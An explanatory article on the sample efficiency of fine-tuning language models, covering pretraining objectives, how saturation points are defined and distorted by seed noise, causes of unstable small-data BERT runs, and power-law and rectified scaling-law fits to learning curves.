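# How many labelled examples fine-tuned language models need, and how pretraining objectives change that number

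## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the learning curve

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in a text. Developers usually train one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) on a very large body of text without human labels. In fine-tuning, they train the same weights further on labelled examples of one task, each pairing an input with the correct output. People generally have to supply those labels, so much of the cost of a classifier depends on how many it needs. The model's scores on the task tend to rise quickly with the first examples and slowly with later ones, until more examples barely improve them. How soon that happens varies with the task, the size of the model and the kind of pretraining.

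### The running task

In the task used as an example throughout, a classifier is given a topic, such as nuclear energy, and a single sentence, and has to decide whether the sentence argues for the topic, argues against it, or does neither. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (Stab, Miller and Gurevych, 2018) introduced the task and defined an argument as a span of text giving evidence or reasoning for or against the topic. An opinion without a reason does not count, so Stab and colleagues labelled a sentence that called for abolishing federal wage standards "no argument". The "no argument" class therefore holds such opinions and background facts as well as sentences that do not address the topic.

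Stab and colleagues collected sentences from web pages on eight topics and had seven crowd workers label each one, at 1.2 cents per label. They considered the labels reliable for 25,492 of the 27,520 sentences: 14,353 with no argument, 4,944 supporting the topic and 6,195 opposing it. The labelling cost $2,774, or about 11 cents per usable example. Labels that need a doctor or a lawyer cost far more. Two trained experts who independently labelled 1,600 of the sentences agreed on only 86% of them, so some of the correct labels are debatable.

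The classes are also uneven, so a program that always answered "no argument" would be right 56% of the time. Many studies therefore report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) for each class. The same program would score 0.24 on macro F1.

### What an encoder and a decoder compute

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises each vector through attention, which mixes in information from other positions in the text. Encoders and decoders differ in which positions can contribute to a given vector.

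An encoder uses the whole text to compute one vector for each token. At each position, a decoder uses only the current token and the tokens before it to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoder can therefore generate text, which an encoder cannot do on its own. The standard encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in two sizes. The smaller has 110 million weights and produces a 768-dimensional vector for each token, and the larger has 340 million weights and produces 1,024-dimensional vectors.

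What a position has access to determines what it can sensibly learn to predict. Decoders train by causal language modelling (CLM), the prediction of each token from those before it. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If each word counts as one token, the loss for the sentence "Nuclear power cuts carbon emissions" has five terms: one for "Nuclear" with nothing before it, one for "power" given "Nuclear", one for "cuts" given "Nuclear power", and so on to "emissions" given the first four words.

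An encoder cannot train this way, because the word it should predict is already in its input. Masked language modelling (MLM) hides some words instead. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the text with a placeholder at each of them, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}).$$

With the third and fifth words hidden, the input becomes "Nuclear power ▢ carbon ▢" and the loss has two terms:

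$$-\log p(\text{cuts} \mid \text{Nuclear power ▢ carbon ▢}) - \log p(\text{emissions} \mid \text{Nuclear power ▢ carbon ▢}).$$

A model that gives "cuts" a probability of 0.2 and "emissions" 0.5 has a loss of 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30 (in natural logarithms). If it gave both words a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The model can use "carbon" to predict "cuts", whereas a decoder would have to predict it from "Nuclear power" alone. However, Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the model fills each blank without knowing what belongs in the other.

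MLM also gets fewer predictions from a given text than CLM, which predicts every token. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of tokens for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with the placeholder and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged, to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning, where the placeholder never appears. They also trained the model to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Controlled experiments comparing how well the objectives work when labels are scarce are fairly recent.

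### Fine-tuning with a classification head

To classify the sentence above, BERT takes in one sequence: a special marker, the topic, a separator, and the sentence. It gives out a vector for each token, of which classification uses only the one at the opening marker. Call it $h$; it has 768 numbers and stands for the whole input. On top the developer places a classification head, here a matrix $W$ with one row per label, three in all, filled at first with random numbers. Multiplying $W$ by $h$ gives three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

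$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{correct label}}.$$

At first the head carries no information, so each label gets a probability of about one third and the loss is near 1.10. Training then computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts every weight in the head and all 110 million in the encoder slightly in the direction that lowers it. Devlin and colleagues made one such update per batch of 32 examples and, on their sentence-classification tasks, went through the training data three times. That makes 12 updates for 100 labelled sentences and 1,875 for 20,000. After training, the classifier gives a new sentence the label with the highest probability.

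A developer can also freeze the encoder and train only the head, which takes less compute. A decoder can use a classification head too, or it can produce the label as its next word when given the topic, the sentence and a request for a label. Adding a few labelled examples to that request is not fine-tuning, because it changes no weights, but it still uses labelled data.

### Why a pretrained model needs fewer labels

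A label with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so all 25,492 labels in the argument corpus supply at most about five kilobytes. A network trained from scratch must use that information to set all its weights, and must learn from the labels alone that "carbon emissions" and "greenhouse gases" are related. A pretrained network has already learned much of this before fine-tuning. In the BERT classifier just described, only the 2,304 weights of the head start from random values.

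Howard and Ruder (2018) made an early measurement of the difference in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. Their model was an LSTM, which predates the transformer and processes words one after another. They pretrained it by CLM on 103 million words of Wikipedia. After fine-tuning on 100 labelled film reviews, it matched the same kind of network trained from scratch on ten times as many. On news articles, the factor was twenty. This factor is the data advantage, or how many times as many labelled examples one method needs to match another's score.

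Pretraining helped most where labels were few. On a question-classification task, it cut the error from 10.67% to 5.69% with the full training set of about 5,500 examples. On the news task, with 120,000 examples, it cut the error only from 5.52% to 5.38%. Enough labels can replace most of the benefit of pretraining, at least on an easy task.

It remains odd that a few hundred examples can steer hundreds of millions of weights without the model simply memorising them. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, offered an explanation: the change that fine-tuning has to make is much simpler than the number of weights suggests. They let training adjust only $d$ numbers, which a fixed random projection $P$ spread across all the weights:

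$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model. They then looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. On a paraphrase task with some 3,700 training examples, the smaller BERT needed 1,608 numbers and the large version of RoBERTa, a BERT trained for longer on more text, needed 207. That is less than a kilobyte. When they retrained a smaller RoBERTa and tested it every 10,000 updates, the required $d$ fell steadily as pretraining went on.

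This fits a result that had surprised Devlin and colleagues. On the same paraphrase task, enlarging BERT from 3 layers to 24 raised accuracy from 79.8% to 87.8%, even though a small training set should be less adequate for a model with more weights. The explanation is suggestive but incomplete. $d$ counts adjustable numbers, not labels, and Aghajanyan and colleagues connect the two through a theoretical bound and correlations with test scores. The 90% threshold is also lenient, because 90% of an 85% accuracy is only 76.5%, on a task with two possible answers.

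### The learning curve

A learning curve plots test performance against the number of labelled examples used for fine-tuning. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes three regions of the curve. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With more data, its error follows a power law, falling by a constant factor each time the data doubles. Eventually the error levels off at a floor. The networks in that study were trained from scratch, and they reached the floor only on toy problems, not on real tasks. Learning curves for fine-tuned models are similar but less regular.

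Fine-tuning results can vary widely when there are few labelled examples. *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (2019) tested the larger BERT with 100 labelled examples per class. On two topic-classification datasets, it did about as well as with 500. On two review datasets with two classes each, it scored 50%, no better than chance. Further pretraining on the unlabelled reviews before fine-tuning drastically improved the result, so the labels had contained enough information, but the original training procedure had failed to use it. Results can also vary between runs on the same labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues found the larger BERT sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times with different random heads and data orderings, and kept the run that did best on held-out examples. Those examples also need labels, which a count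 of training examples leaves out.

The score then rises steeply. *Train After You Measure* (2026) tracked a 0.8-billion-parameter model as it learned to sort one person's emails by type. From one training-set size to the next, the gain per 100 labels was 36.3 points, then 3.0, 7.4, 0.7 and −2.4. It first fell below one point at 300 labels. The test set had only one or two emails of some types, so the increase to 7.4 and the final drop deserve little weight, but the fall from 36.3 points to single figures is too large to be noise.

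Some learning curves begin above chance. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the encoder answered 69.4% of test items correctly before any fine-tuning, 74.3% after training on 143 labelled rows, and 86.9% after 2,818. Accuracy rose by about 3.4 percentage points per hundred rows over the first 143 rows and by about half a point per hundred over the rest. The curve bends without levelling off, and a formula fitted to it put the eventual plateau at 99.9%, so a bend in a learning curve is weak evidence that a model has stopped improving.

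A learning curve goes flat when the model reaches its ceiling, the best score it can attain on a task however many labelled examples it gets. The ceiling depends partly on the task and partly on the model. Mislabelled or ambiguous examples set a limit that no model can pass, and in the argument corpus the experts' 86% agreement is a rough indication of where that limit might be. Among the speech recognisers in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, one with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860. A curve that flattens later can therefore be a sign of a better model, one that keeps improving with more data after a weaker model has stopped.

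The saturation point is the number of labelled examples beyond which adding more helps little, as defined by a stated rule such as reaching 95% of the best score. In *Diversity Over Size*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2022) reached that 95% for argument mining with at least 85% fewer training examples. They chose those examples carefully and used a model already trained on related tasks, so the figure does not apply to a plain BERT trained on an arbitrary sample.

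### Two quantities with one name

Papers use "data efficiency" to mean two different things. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), it means the number of labelled examples a task requires to reach a desired score. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues call CLM more "data-efficient" than MLM, referring to the amount of pretraining text. Early in pretraining, CLM models scored higher after fine-tuning than MLM models pretrained for the same number of steps, at about 2.4 million tokens per step. Every model had the same fine-tuning budget of at most 32,000 labelled examples per task, so the finding doesn't show which objective would need fewer labels.

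Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning, but nobody has to label it. BERT's pretraining text ran to 3.3 billion words, and its developers paid for the computation once, for every later task. Labels have to be bought again for each new task. Here "sample efficiency" refers only to how few labelled examples a model needs to reach a given score.

Unlabelled text from the task itself counts as pretraining data, but it can take the place of labels. Howard and Ruder's model, fine-tuned on 100 labelled film reviews, matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it had also continued pretraining on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on 10,000. As few as 100,000 tokens of such text can help, according to *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024). A comparison between two pretraining methods is hard to interpret if only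 one of the models has had access to this kind of text.

The first question is how many labelled examples a given model needs on a given task before its learning curve flattens. The second, which depends on the first, is whether changing the pretraining objective for the same task makes the curve flatten earlier, flatten at a higher score, or only start at a higher score.

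## How a saturation point is measured, and how noise distorts it

To find a saturation point, researchers fine-tune a model on training sets of several sizes, test it after each run and apply a rule to the scores. Different rules can give very different saturation points for the same scores. Noise in the scores also distorts the result.

### The rules in use

Many researchers judge the flattening by eye. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) plotted RoBERTa-large's scores on four text-classification tasks after training on 50 to 1,000 examples and on the full training sets. The scores began to level off above 500 examples. *SFT-TA* (2025), which fine-tuned language models to identify themes in texts, tried 100 to 900 examples and put saturation near 300. Such judgements depend partly on the scale of the horizontal axis. If a linear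 axis runs to 25,600 examples, the first 1,600 take up a sixteenth of its width, and almost any curve seems to rise steeply and then flatten. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width, the same curve bends gradually.

Another rule defines the saturation point as the training-set size with the best score. If scores are still rising slowly, that is just the largest size tested.

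*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) uses a less arbitrary rule, defining the saturation point as the smallest tested number of examples at which a model reaches 95% of its own best score. The study put its examples in the prompt and changed no weights, but the rule also works for fine-tuning.

*Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) looked instead for the point where the improvement drops below a threshold of 0.2. On a film-review dataset this point came at 19% of the training data, where the estimated accuracy was within 2.44 points of the accuracy with all the data. A threshold of this kind has a clear meaning only if the step size is clear as well, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a classifier with two equally common classes gets these results:

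| Labelled examples | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70 | 80 | 84 | 85 | 85.5 |

Between 1,600 and 6,400 examples, accuracy rises by 0.02 points per hundred examples, or 0.5 points per doubling. Only the per-doubling rate exceeds 0.2.

The 95% rule sets a target of 0.95 × 85.5 = 81.2%, which lies between the scores at 400 and 1,600 examples. Interpolating on a logarithmic axis gives

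$$N = 400 \times 4^{(81.225 - 80)/(84 - 80)} \approx 610.$$

Without interpolation, the answer would be 1,600, the first tested size above the target. Small changes to the rule move the result a long way:

| Rule | Target accuracy (%) | Saturation point |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the best score, on a curve that stops at 1,600 examples | 79.8 | about 390 |
| 95% of the best score | 81.2 | about 610 |
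| 95% of the gain above chance | 83.7 | about 1,450 |
| 99% of the best score | 84.6 | about 3,900 |
| Size with the best score | 85.5 | 25,600 |

The 95% rule is also more lenient than it sounds. The classifier's best accuracy is 85.5%, so it meets the rule at 81.2%, where it makes about 30% more errors. If its best accuracy were 98%, it would meet the rule at 93.1%, with more than three times as many errors as at its best.

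### What the 95% is a share of

A two-class classifier can reach 50% accuracy by guessing, so 95% of the best score includes 50 points that required no labels. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* that BERT, before any fine-tuning, classified 49.7% of film reviews correctly because it called nearly all of them positive. Nine labelled examples raised accuracy to 60.3%, but the words that most influenced its negative predictions were still common words irrelevant to the task. Words such as "bad" and "good" became important only with about ten times as many examples. Some of the earliest rise in a learning curve therefore comes from the model no longer giving everything the same label.

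Measuring the gain above chance removes the free 50 points. With macro F1 the baseline is different again, 0.24 in the argument-mining task.

If a model can already do a task, its progress should be measured from its score before fine-tuning rather than from chance. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion weights correctly answered 85% of the yes-or-no questions in a dataset called BoolQ before fine-tuning, and 90% at best afterwards. The 95% rule puts the saturation point at 95% of the best score, or 85.5%, so by that rule the model was nearly saturated before fine-tuning. The study measured progress from the untuned score, using the area under the curve, and by that measure BoolQ was the slowest to improve of its 30 tasks.

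The best score is also uncertain because it depends on where the curve stops, so a saturation point from a short curve is best read as a lower limit. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on 100 to 9,625 machine-generated examples, and the model's score was still rising at the end. It reached 20.2 with 1,000 examples and 22.8 with all of them. Had the experiment stopped at 1,000, the 95% threshold would have been 19.2, and saturation would have been placed below 1,000 examples. With the full curve, the threshold is 21.7, which the model reached with more than 1,000 examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* describes a similar effect: models often seemed to saturate before their prompts were full, yet versions that accepted longer prompts improved further.

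### Comparing two curves

We can compare two models' learning curves vertically, by the difference in their scores at the same number of examples, or horizontally, by the number of examples each needs to reach the same score. The horizontal comparison gives the data advantage. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. In the table below, model A is the invented classifier from before, and B and C are invented competitors.

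| Labelled examples | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 | Saturation point (95% rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy (%) | 70 | 80 | 84 | 85 | 85.5 | about 610 |
| Model B, accuracy (%) | 80 | 84 | 85 | 85.5 | 85.5 | about 150 |
| Model C, accuracy (%) | 75 | 85 | 89 | 90 | 90.5 | about 560 |

B needs a quarter as many examples as A to reach any given score from 80% to 85.5%. But when both are trained on the same number of examples, B's lead in score shrinks from ten points to zero as that number grows. Someone who compared them only at 25,600 examples would conclude that B's pretraining had no benefit.

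C's accuracy is five points higher than A's at every size. C's data advantage over A is 2 at 80% accuracy and 16 at 85%, and is undefined above 85.5% because A never exceeds that accuracy. Yet the two models have almost the same saturation point, because the 95% rule is relative to each model's own best score. Saturation points alone therefore don't show which model needs fewer labels to reach a given score. A data advantage must be reported at a stated score or, as in some studies discussed later, as an average over a range of scores.

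*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) compares ordinary and prompt-based fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With 16 examples per class, ordinary fine-tuning scored 48.4% and the best prompt-based version scored 79.7%. The curves met at around 256 examples per class. The gap in scores thus fell from 31 points to about zero, while ordinary fine-tuning needed at most 16 times as many examples to reach 79.7%. On an easier two-class task, Gao and colleagues judged the prompt-based method nearly saturated at 32 training examples. They also used 32 labelled examples for validation, to choose among training settings, so the method needed 64 labelled examples in total.

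### Where the noise comes from

The random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, adds noise because it determines both the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. The choice of which examples to label also adds noise, especially when there are few, because a sample of 16 per class can easily miss a whole type of case.

Gao and colleagues drew five different training sets of 16 examples per class for each task. Across the five, the standard deviation of the scores from ordinary fine-tuning was 3.8 points on film reviews, 6.4 on one sentence-inference task and 14.3 on a test of grammatical judgement. Five training sets give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a gap of three or four points between two models trained on this few examples could easily be due to chance.

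Random seeds alone can have effects as large. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on a large question-matching dataset to 18.2 on a small version of RTE, a two-class inference task, where mean accuracy was 69.6%. Ordinary scatter is unlikely to explain a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Two runs at about 47% and three at about 84% would produce roughly that mean and standard deviation, which suggests that some runs learned nothing. Across all 13 tasks, training-set size correlated only weakly with the standard deviation (−0.25). If small training sets directly caused the instability, the correlation would probably be stronger.

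### Why small fine-tuning runs fail

Two studies from 2020 used the larger BERT to look for the cause. *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used eight datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. Four had fewer than 10,000 training examples, and the study also cut all eight down to 1,000. It started from the usual three passes through the data and repeated most settings with 20 seeds. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) used 25 seeds per setting and counted a run as failed if it ended up no better than always choosing the most common label.

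Both found a fault in the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. (A gradient records how the loss would change with each weight.) The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average $m$ of the gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and changes each weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam normally corrects for this, but the version that Devlin and colleagues released with BERT left the correction out, and many software libraries copied it. Without the correction, update number $t$ is too large by a factor of

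$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}, \qquad \beta_1 = 0.9,\ \beta_2 = 0.999.$$

Without the correction, steps are too large by a factor of 3.2 at the first update, about 6.5 at the tenth and still 3.3 at the 96th. Three passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 32 take only 96 updates, so every step in the run is more than three times too large. In a run on hundreds of thousands of examples, the factor is close to one for most updates. Zhang and colleagues trained 50 models on RTE without the correction, and 48% scored below 55%, close to guessing. Restoring the correction greatly reduced the spread of scores on all four small datasets.

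The second cause is too few updates. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three larger datasets. When they trained for three passes over these examples, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained for as many updates as the full data would have required, no runs failed on two datasets and one failed on the third. Average scores were still lower than with the full data, so having fewer examples reduced accuracy but did not by itself cause the failures. In the failed runs, the gradients almost vanished in the lower layers, and the loss stayed close to that of random guessing.

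Zhang and colleagues added a third cause, BERT's top layers, which seem too specialised in predicting hidden words to be a good starting point for other tasks. Resetting one to six of these layers to random values before fine-tuning raised average scores on all the datasets under the three-pass recipe. With 1,000 examples of MNLI, a three-class inference task, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.4%, and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points to 0.6. Training for longer without any reset reached 67.5%, so the remedies overlap, and a developer may not need all of them.

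Mosbach and colleagues recommended the corrected optimiser, a low learning rate (the setting that scales each update) and 20 passes instead of three. Their results over 25 seeds, below, are given as accuracy for RTE and F1 for the paraphrase task. The score for grammatical judgement is a correlation multiplied by 100, on which guessing scores zero.

| Task | Recipe | Mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
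|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | original | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 |
| RTE | recommended | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| Paraphrase | original | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 |
| Paraphrase | recommended | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| Grammatical judgement | original | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 |
| Grammatical judgement | recommended | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

These training choices affect the shape of learning curves as well as their noise. If every point on a curve uses three passes over the data, the number of updates grows with the number of labels, and the curve shows the effect of both. On the paraphrase task, Zhang and colleagues' BERT, trained with the corrected optimiser for three passes, scored 80.5 on 1,000 examples and 90.8 on the full set of about 3,700, a gain of 10.3 points. With longer training and reset top layers, the scores were 86.0 and 91.0, a gain of 5.0 points. About half of the apparent benefit of the extra labels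 had come from the training recipe. Older saturation points for BERT may therefore be too high, particularly where the study fixed the number of passes.

### Larger models

Both 2020 studies concern encoders with a few hundred million weights, and the optimiser fault occurred only in certain software. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in the smaller BERT. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether the problem persists in newer and larger models.

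Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training datasets, they retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any effect of the data they had measured. The training set had 59,107 rows, so a large training set does not guarantee stable scores.

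They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA may add noise in some settings. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a model with 60 million weights to write database queries, using three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.8 points when training updated all the weights, 1.3 with fairly large LoRA matrices and 6.3 with the smallest. But *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) found standard deviations of only 0.07 to 0.14 points across three LoRA runs on MNLI.

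When training conditions are marginal, as when many labels are wrong, the random seed can determine whether fine-tuning succeeds. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained the language model Llama-2 on a classification task with 40% of the labels flipped. The errors did no harm with one seed, lowered the score by 11% with another, and made the model collapse with a third. A careful labelling project would produce far fewer errors than this.

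Differences between seeds can create a false saturation point. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to pick the one true statement about an image out of three. With their original seed, accuracy was 95.1% with 2,000 training examples, 96.1% with 2,348, 96.5% with 2,600 and 96.0% with 3,000, so it appeared to saturate at 2,600. When they repeated all four sizes with three new seeds, average accuracy was nearly the same at every size (96.0%, 96.0%, 95.9% and 95.9%), and the best size differed from seed to seed.

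For the original seed, a 95% interval for the gain from 2,000 to 2,348 examples excluded zero. But the interval only accounts for the choice of test items, not for how the gain might change if the model were trained again.

### How selecting runs moves the saturation point

When scores vary this much, the curve depends on which runs a study reports. In Mosbach and colleagues' results for the paraphrase task, the two recipes differ by 6.3 points on average but by only half a point in their best runs, so reporting only the best runs would have hidden most of the difference.

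Suppose that one in four of the invented classifier's runs at 400 examples fails and scores 50%, while the others score 80%. The mean at that size drops to 72.5%, and the 95% rule now gives a saturation point of about 1,150 instead of 610. With the median, the rule would still give 610.

Suppose instead that no runs fail but the scores vary, with a standard deviation of 4 points at 100 and 400 examples and 0.5 points at 25,600. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting it adds 4.7 points at the two small sizes and 0.6 at the largest, and the saturation point falls to about 270. Averaging only the best seeds has the same effect to a lesser degree, which matters for the argument-mining comparison of the encoders ERNIE 2.0 and RoBERTa discussed later.

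Devlin and colleagues kept the best of several runs, judged on validation examples, which are few when labels are scarce. Zhang and colleagues simulated this procedure using their 50 runs per task. Choosing from more runs raised the selected run's validation score, but beyond a certain number its test score fell because the selection had overfitted to the validation examples. They advised choosing from 5 or 10 runs.

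Some studies plot the best score so far, replacing any drop with the highest score from a smaller training set. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* does this, using one fixed seed, on the reasonable ground that nobody would use a larger set that gave a worse model. It describes such drops as rare, so the effect on its own results is probably small. In general, though, the method makes noise look like improvement. If a model's true accuracy is the same at five sizes and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score so far rises on average by 1.1 points at the second size, then by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 at the next three, which looks like a learning curve approaching its ceiling. The method would also remove the drop at 3,000 examples in the results from Hoque and Hossain's original seed, which was the only visible sign that something was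 wrong.

The remedy for this noise is to report the mean or median of several runs together with their spread. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found 415 papers that dealt with randomness, but 254 of them only acknowledged it. They also warn that changing the seed can reverse the ranking of two models.

How many runs are enough depends on the size of the difference. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two conditions with 90% probability, at the 5% significance level, when the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$:

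$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \text{ runs per condition.}$$

They would have needed about 11 runs per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. For the invented classifier with a standard deviation of one point, two runs per size would be enough to detect the four-point gain between 400 and 1,600 examples. Detecting the one-point gain after that would take 21 runs per size, and the final half-point gain would take 84. This is a practical reason to use the 95% rule, even though it is lenient. Its target often falls where the curve is still fairly steep, so a few seeds can locate it, whereas a 99% rule or a search for the best size depends on differences that hardly anyone has the resources to measure.

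## Formulas for the curve and for what pretraining contributes

A formula fitted to a learning curve keeps more information than a saturation point, which reduces the curve to one number. The formula can predict results at untested training-set sizes, and its parameters correspond to different ways pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed. Most of these formulas describe a model's loss on test examples, where lower is better, rather than its accuracy or F1.

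### A power law with a floor

The simplest formula is

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $D$ is the number of labelled examples and $L(D)$ is the test loss. $E$ is the floor, the counterpart of the ceiling on a score. The rest, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the excess loss. To halve it, $D^{\beta}$ has to double, which means multiplying $D$ by $2^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, about 10 when it is 0.3, 32 when it is 0.2 and 1,024 when it is 0.1.

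If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the excess loss is 1 with 100 examples, the excess loss halves with every fourfold increase in data. It is 0.5 with 400 examples, 0.25 with 1,600, 0.125 with 6,400 and 0.06 with 25,600. The later part of this curve looks flat on linear axes, but the whole curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A power law therefore has no inherent saturation point, and any saturation point depends on the rule a researcher uses to define it.

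*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 labelled reviews and measured the variance of their prediction errors. A power law with an exponent of 0.318 and a floor of 2.17 fitted the variance almost perfectly. By that formula, the variance is 3.40 with 1,000 reviews and 2.91 with 5,000. About a quarter of the variance at 5,000 reviews is above the floor, and halving that excess would take 8.8 times as many reviews, or 44,000.

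### The rectified law

The power law gives an infinite loss at zero examples, which is clearly wrong for a model that has already learned from pretraining. To measure what happens instead, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion weights on three datasets: English-to-Chinese translation, summarisation, and a mixture of tasks with written instructions. The training sets started at 200 examples and doubled in size up to 1,638,400. They trained each model three times at each training-set size and searched for good learning rates and batch sizes.

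On logarithmic axes the curves started with a shallow slope, became steeper and then ran almost straight. Lin and colleagues call the shallow part the pre-power phase and the straight part the power phase. A power law with a floor cannot take this shape. Its slope on logarithmic axes is

$$\frac{d \log L}{d \log D} = -\beta \cdot \frac{L - E}{L},$$

or $\beta$ times the share of the loss that is still above the floor. That share only shrinks as data are added, so the curve is steepest at the start and can only flatten. Lin and colleagues proved the same for the slightly more general version that they tested, which raises the whole right-hand side of the power law to a further power.

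Their rectified law adds one term to the denominator:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$D_l$ represents what pretraining has taught the model about the task. The slope contains an extra factor, $D^{\beta}/(D_l + D^{\beta})$, which is close to zero when the labelled examples add little to what the model already knows and close to one when they far outweigh it. Early in the curve, this factor rises faster than the excess share falls, so the curve steepens. The average error of the fit, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.007 for the rectified law and 0.036 for the older one. Both laws have four adjustable parameters, so the better fit does not come from extra flexibility.

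The formula adds $D_l$, which Lin and colleagues call the "pre-learned data size", to $D^{\beta}$ rather than to $D$, so its equivalent in labelled examples is $D_l^{1/\beta}$. Take an invented model with $\beta = 0.5$, $D_l = 20$, $B = 20$ and $E = 0.5$. Its pretraining is equivalent to $20^2 = 400$ labelled examples. Its excess loss is $20/(20 + \sqrt{D})$, which is 1 before fine-tuning and halves at 400 examples. It halves again at 3,600 examples, 9 times as many, and again at 19,600, another 5.4 times as many. With more data this factor approaches 4, the value for a plain power law with the same exponent.

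The invented model's early phase looks flat only on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, its learning curve has the usual steep early rise, since the first 400 examples remove 0.5 of the model's loss and the next 3,200 remove 0.25.

The law also suits text generators better than classifiers with a new head. Lin and colleagues' models could already produce translations or summaries of some quality, so their loss before fine-tuning reflected their pretraining. An encoder with a randomly initialised classification head starts with a loss near that of guessing, however good its pretraining, so any benefit from pretraining can appear only after the head has learned from a few examples.

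### What causes the two phases

Models entered the power phase later on harder tasks, and stronger models entered it earlier. Almost all had entered it by the time their loss fell below 2.2, a regularity that Lin and colleagues could not explain. The finding about stronger models is a little surprising, because in the formula the slope is steepest at

$$D = \left(D_l^2 + \frac{B D_l}{E}\right)^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

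For the invented model this is 1,200 examples. Doubling $D_l$ to 40 would raise it to 3,200, so more prior knowledge alone would delay the power phase. Stronger models must therefore differ in other parameters too.

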